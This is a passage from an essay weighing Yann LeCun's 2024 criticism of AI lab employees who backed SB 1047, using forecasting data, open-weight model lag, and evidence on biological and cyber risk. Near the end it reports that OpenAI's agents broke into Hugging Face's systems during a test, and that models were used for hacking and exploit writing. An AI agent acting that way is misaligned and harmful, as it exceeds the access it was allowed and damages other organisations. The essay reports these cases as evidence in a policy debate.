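Others had less of a research record. Saunders had spent about three years at OpenAI, Keele is a lawyer, and Kokotajlo came to AI from philosophy and stayed at OpenAI for about two years. LeCun's description fits Kokotajlo best, yet he had one of the better forecasting records on the list. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast in which companies spent more and more on larger models and chatbots became popular.

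These six are a poor sample of the signers because reporters name famous people. Together, Axios and Tech.co named only these six of the more than 110 signers, and some of the others were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how experienced the typical signer was. OpenAI had grown very fast in the year before the letter, and many of its staff were new to the company, though not necessarily to the field. LeCun may have been right about the typical signer.

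Since then, experienced researchers have voiced the worry too. Olah and Leike signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI development, according to Zvi. Nolan reported that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, also signed it. The statement asked for something different from SB 1047, but its signers shared the belief that AI was moving fast enough to need preparation.

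A tournament held in 2022 provides some evidence on the separate question of whether experience improves forecasts. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI and other fields, and "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record of predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

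| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little, but the specialists were less wrong. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend. The formula did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly, so its success only modestly supports extrapolation, which LeCun distrusted.

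The tournament did not compare junior researchers with senior ones and had only four results in AI, but it does count against the idea that knowing the field better makes people expect less of it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were also more worried about the long-run threat from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. But people who had forecast the 38 questions well were no more likely to hold one view of long-run risk than another, so good short-term forecasts are a weak guide to whose fears are correct.

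LeCun himself made a clearly wrong prediction about the subject on which he later called the signers naïve. In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this from text. Within a year, ChatGPT could answer such questions. This one mistake doesn't discredit his long career.

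### How hard the next steps were

LeCun would have been right about the difficulty of "the next steps in AI" if progress had stalled after September 2024, or if it had required a design very different from the ones the labs were using. The first evidence against him came on 12 September, the day after his post, when OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train this LLM to work through a problem at length before answering. On a hard mathematics exam for American school students, it solved about 45 percent of the problems on the first attempt, compared with about 9 percent for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024).

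OpenAI's researchers had these results before the public did, and at least 15 signers worked at OpenAI. Some of them may well have known more about the next step than LeCun did when he accused them of underestimating it.

Progress in mathematics then became much faster. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported. In November 2026 mathematicians got a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed. It had been open since 1859 and was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

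Reinforcement learning did much of this, so it does not refute LeCun's claim about LLMs, which he qualified with "just by scaling." That qualification does little to support his post, because the labs quickly found the additional method themselves and added it to the models they already had. The signers did not say that text prediction alone would produce dangerous models.

LeCun now says that today's AI replays accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. He said this at a press event in Seoul in October 2026, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He also said that progress comes gradually and in many areas, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and take over. Mathematics and software development are large exceptions, partly because AI companies use software to build their next models.

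LeCun prefers to judge AI by physical skill. At the same event, he said that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that "level five" cars, which would drive themselves anywhere a person could, do not exist (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He concluded that understanding language "turns out to be easy" and understanding the real world does not. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he contrasted AI that proves theorems with robots that struggle with housework.

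LeCun is right about the contrast, though the robots are improving too. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* reported that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. That was a proof of concept on a narrow job, and a factory is far more orderly than a home. A test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis described the same month, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, is more awkward for LeCun. General-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten tasks, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is far too unreliable for a kitchen, but surprisingly good for a kind of model that LeCun expects to be of little use there.

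World models have also made some progress. *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026) reports that Quentin Garrido, a researcher at LeCun's company AMI Labs, described a study in which robots succeeded at 70 percent of their tasks. Garrido proposed combining a world model with a vision-language-action model, which chooses movements quickly. Developers usually build vision-language-action models on language models, so his proposal looks more like merging the two approaches than replacing one with the other. The 70 percent can't be compared with the other two success rates because the tasks were different.

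At the end of October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in which they say a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, Cadot (2026) wrote only that LeCun "perhaps" has his proof. If the result holds up, it would support his view that making models larger is a wasteful way for them to learn about the world, but it would not show that large models cannot learn enough to be useful or dangerous.

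LeCun's larger claim, that LLMs will not reach human-level AI, has not been refuted. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he repeated it in Paris in July 2026, calling LLMs useful but no route to real intelligence. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show whether the system that produced it could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. But the claim has no deadline, and only a human-level LLM could refute it, so LLMs could improve a great deal without proving him wrong. His post was about the near future and the labs' "ability to make fast progress", and on that he was badly wrong, at least for mathematics and code.

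### How large the leads were

It is hard to test whether the signers wildly overestimated their employers' lead, because none of them is on record with an estimate. The best available substitute is to measure how long the leads have lasted. LeCun's charge is more plausible if rivals catch up within a few months than if one company stays far ahead for years.

Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, usually by taking an open-weight model's score and finding how much earlier a closed model reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this method and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

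The gap is wider in some areas. In cybersecurity it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate for the period it covers.

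Open models lagged further behind when LeCun wrote. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that the lag peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. An OpenAI employee who believed in September 2024 that the company was most of a year ahead of the best open models would have been about right, but wrong to expect that lead to last.

The closed labs' models also score close to one another. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of the main models from OpenAI and Google, both at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Newer closed models soon overtook it. The ranking changes every few weeks, which is good evidence for LeCun's view that no company can stay far ahead for long.

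All these comparisons leave out the labs' unreleased models. Nolan reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had a research system more capable than the model it had just released. An employee's estimate of the lead may therefore be higher than the public figures and still be correct, unless rivals are holding back equally strong models.

Meta's own history supports LeCun's argument. In September 2024 its largest Llama model was among the strongest open-weight models. The Chinese company DeepSeek overtook Meta within months, and by December 2026 the best American open-weight model came from Amazon. LeCun's warning would have been apt for any of the three signers at Meta who thought their employer had a secure lead in open models.

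A lead measured in months does not reveal how different two models are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one lab is three months ahead of another, and that capability is measured in points on an index:

- If the best models gain half a point a month, the gap is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points, which few users would notice.
- If they gain 2 points a month, the gap is 6 points.
- If they gain 6 points a month, the gap is 18 points, and the leading lab may have a model that can do jobs its rival's model cannot attempt.

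Epoch AI found that its four-month lag corresponded to about 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier Epoch AI estimate, a three-month lag equaled about 7 points. Both equal 2 points a month or slightly more. A lag can also shrink without the capability gap narrowing. If it falls from nine months to three but progress becomes three times as fast, the follower is still the same number of points behind.

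So LeCun was probably right that leads are short in months, although a short lead can still be a large one in capability.

### Biological and cyber risk

The companies' own safety assessments are the most direct evidence on the letter's two examples, biological weapons and cyberattacks. But a company that sells a model has reasons to influence how dangerous it appears.

In September 2024 OpenAI rated o1-preview a "medium" risk for biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It judged that the model could somewhat help experts but not beginners, who would still lack hands-on laboratory skill. Over the next year, OpenAI and Anthropic became less confident that their models could not help beginners. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security and misuse protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical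 training obtain such weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as "high" capability in biology. Both companies called these steps precautionary, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 went further, reporting that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at giving advice on laboratory problems. LeCun's point about physical skill is a reasonable objection here, because a successful experiment also takes manual skill and materials, which a model's advice can't supply. The need for them gives some protection, but nobody has measured well how much.

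Safeguards are weaker on open-weight models. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model a few months behind the best closed ones, refused none of the sensitive biology or hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is a problem for LeCun's defence of open release, because a company can improve the safeguards on a model it runs itself but can't recall one that people have already downloaded. AISI called the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reported, but acknowledged that open models bring privacy, lower costs and independence from their suppliers.

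The evidence on hacking is stronger, because LLMs are best at work done on computers. AISI's 2025 report found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024, and that one model had completed tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them.

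By 2026 this was no longer limited to the best closed models. In October Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. State lawmakers, including Wiener, later described such behaviour as a "warning shot" in a letter quoted by the California State Senate. They asked the labs to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify.

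None of these cases reached the scale of the bill's "critical harm", but the signers had predicted a risk, not a catastrophe by 2026. "Soon" was a fair word for cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed because it consists almost entirely of tests and precautions.

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the 2026 incidents. He blamed poor oversight and badly designed test environments, and said the agents had done what people asked. He may be right about the cause, since careless engineering can explain a break-in without assuming that machines have their own goals. But he also called the incidents "totally preventable", and the signers had asked for a law that would make companies take reasonable care to prevent such incidents.
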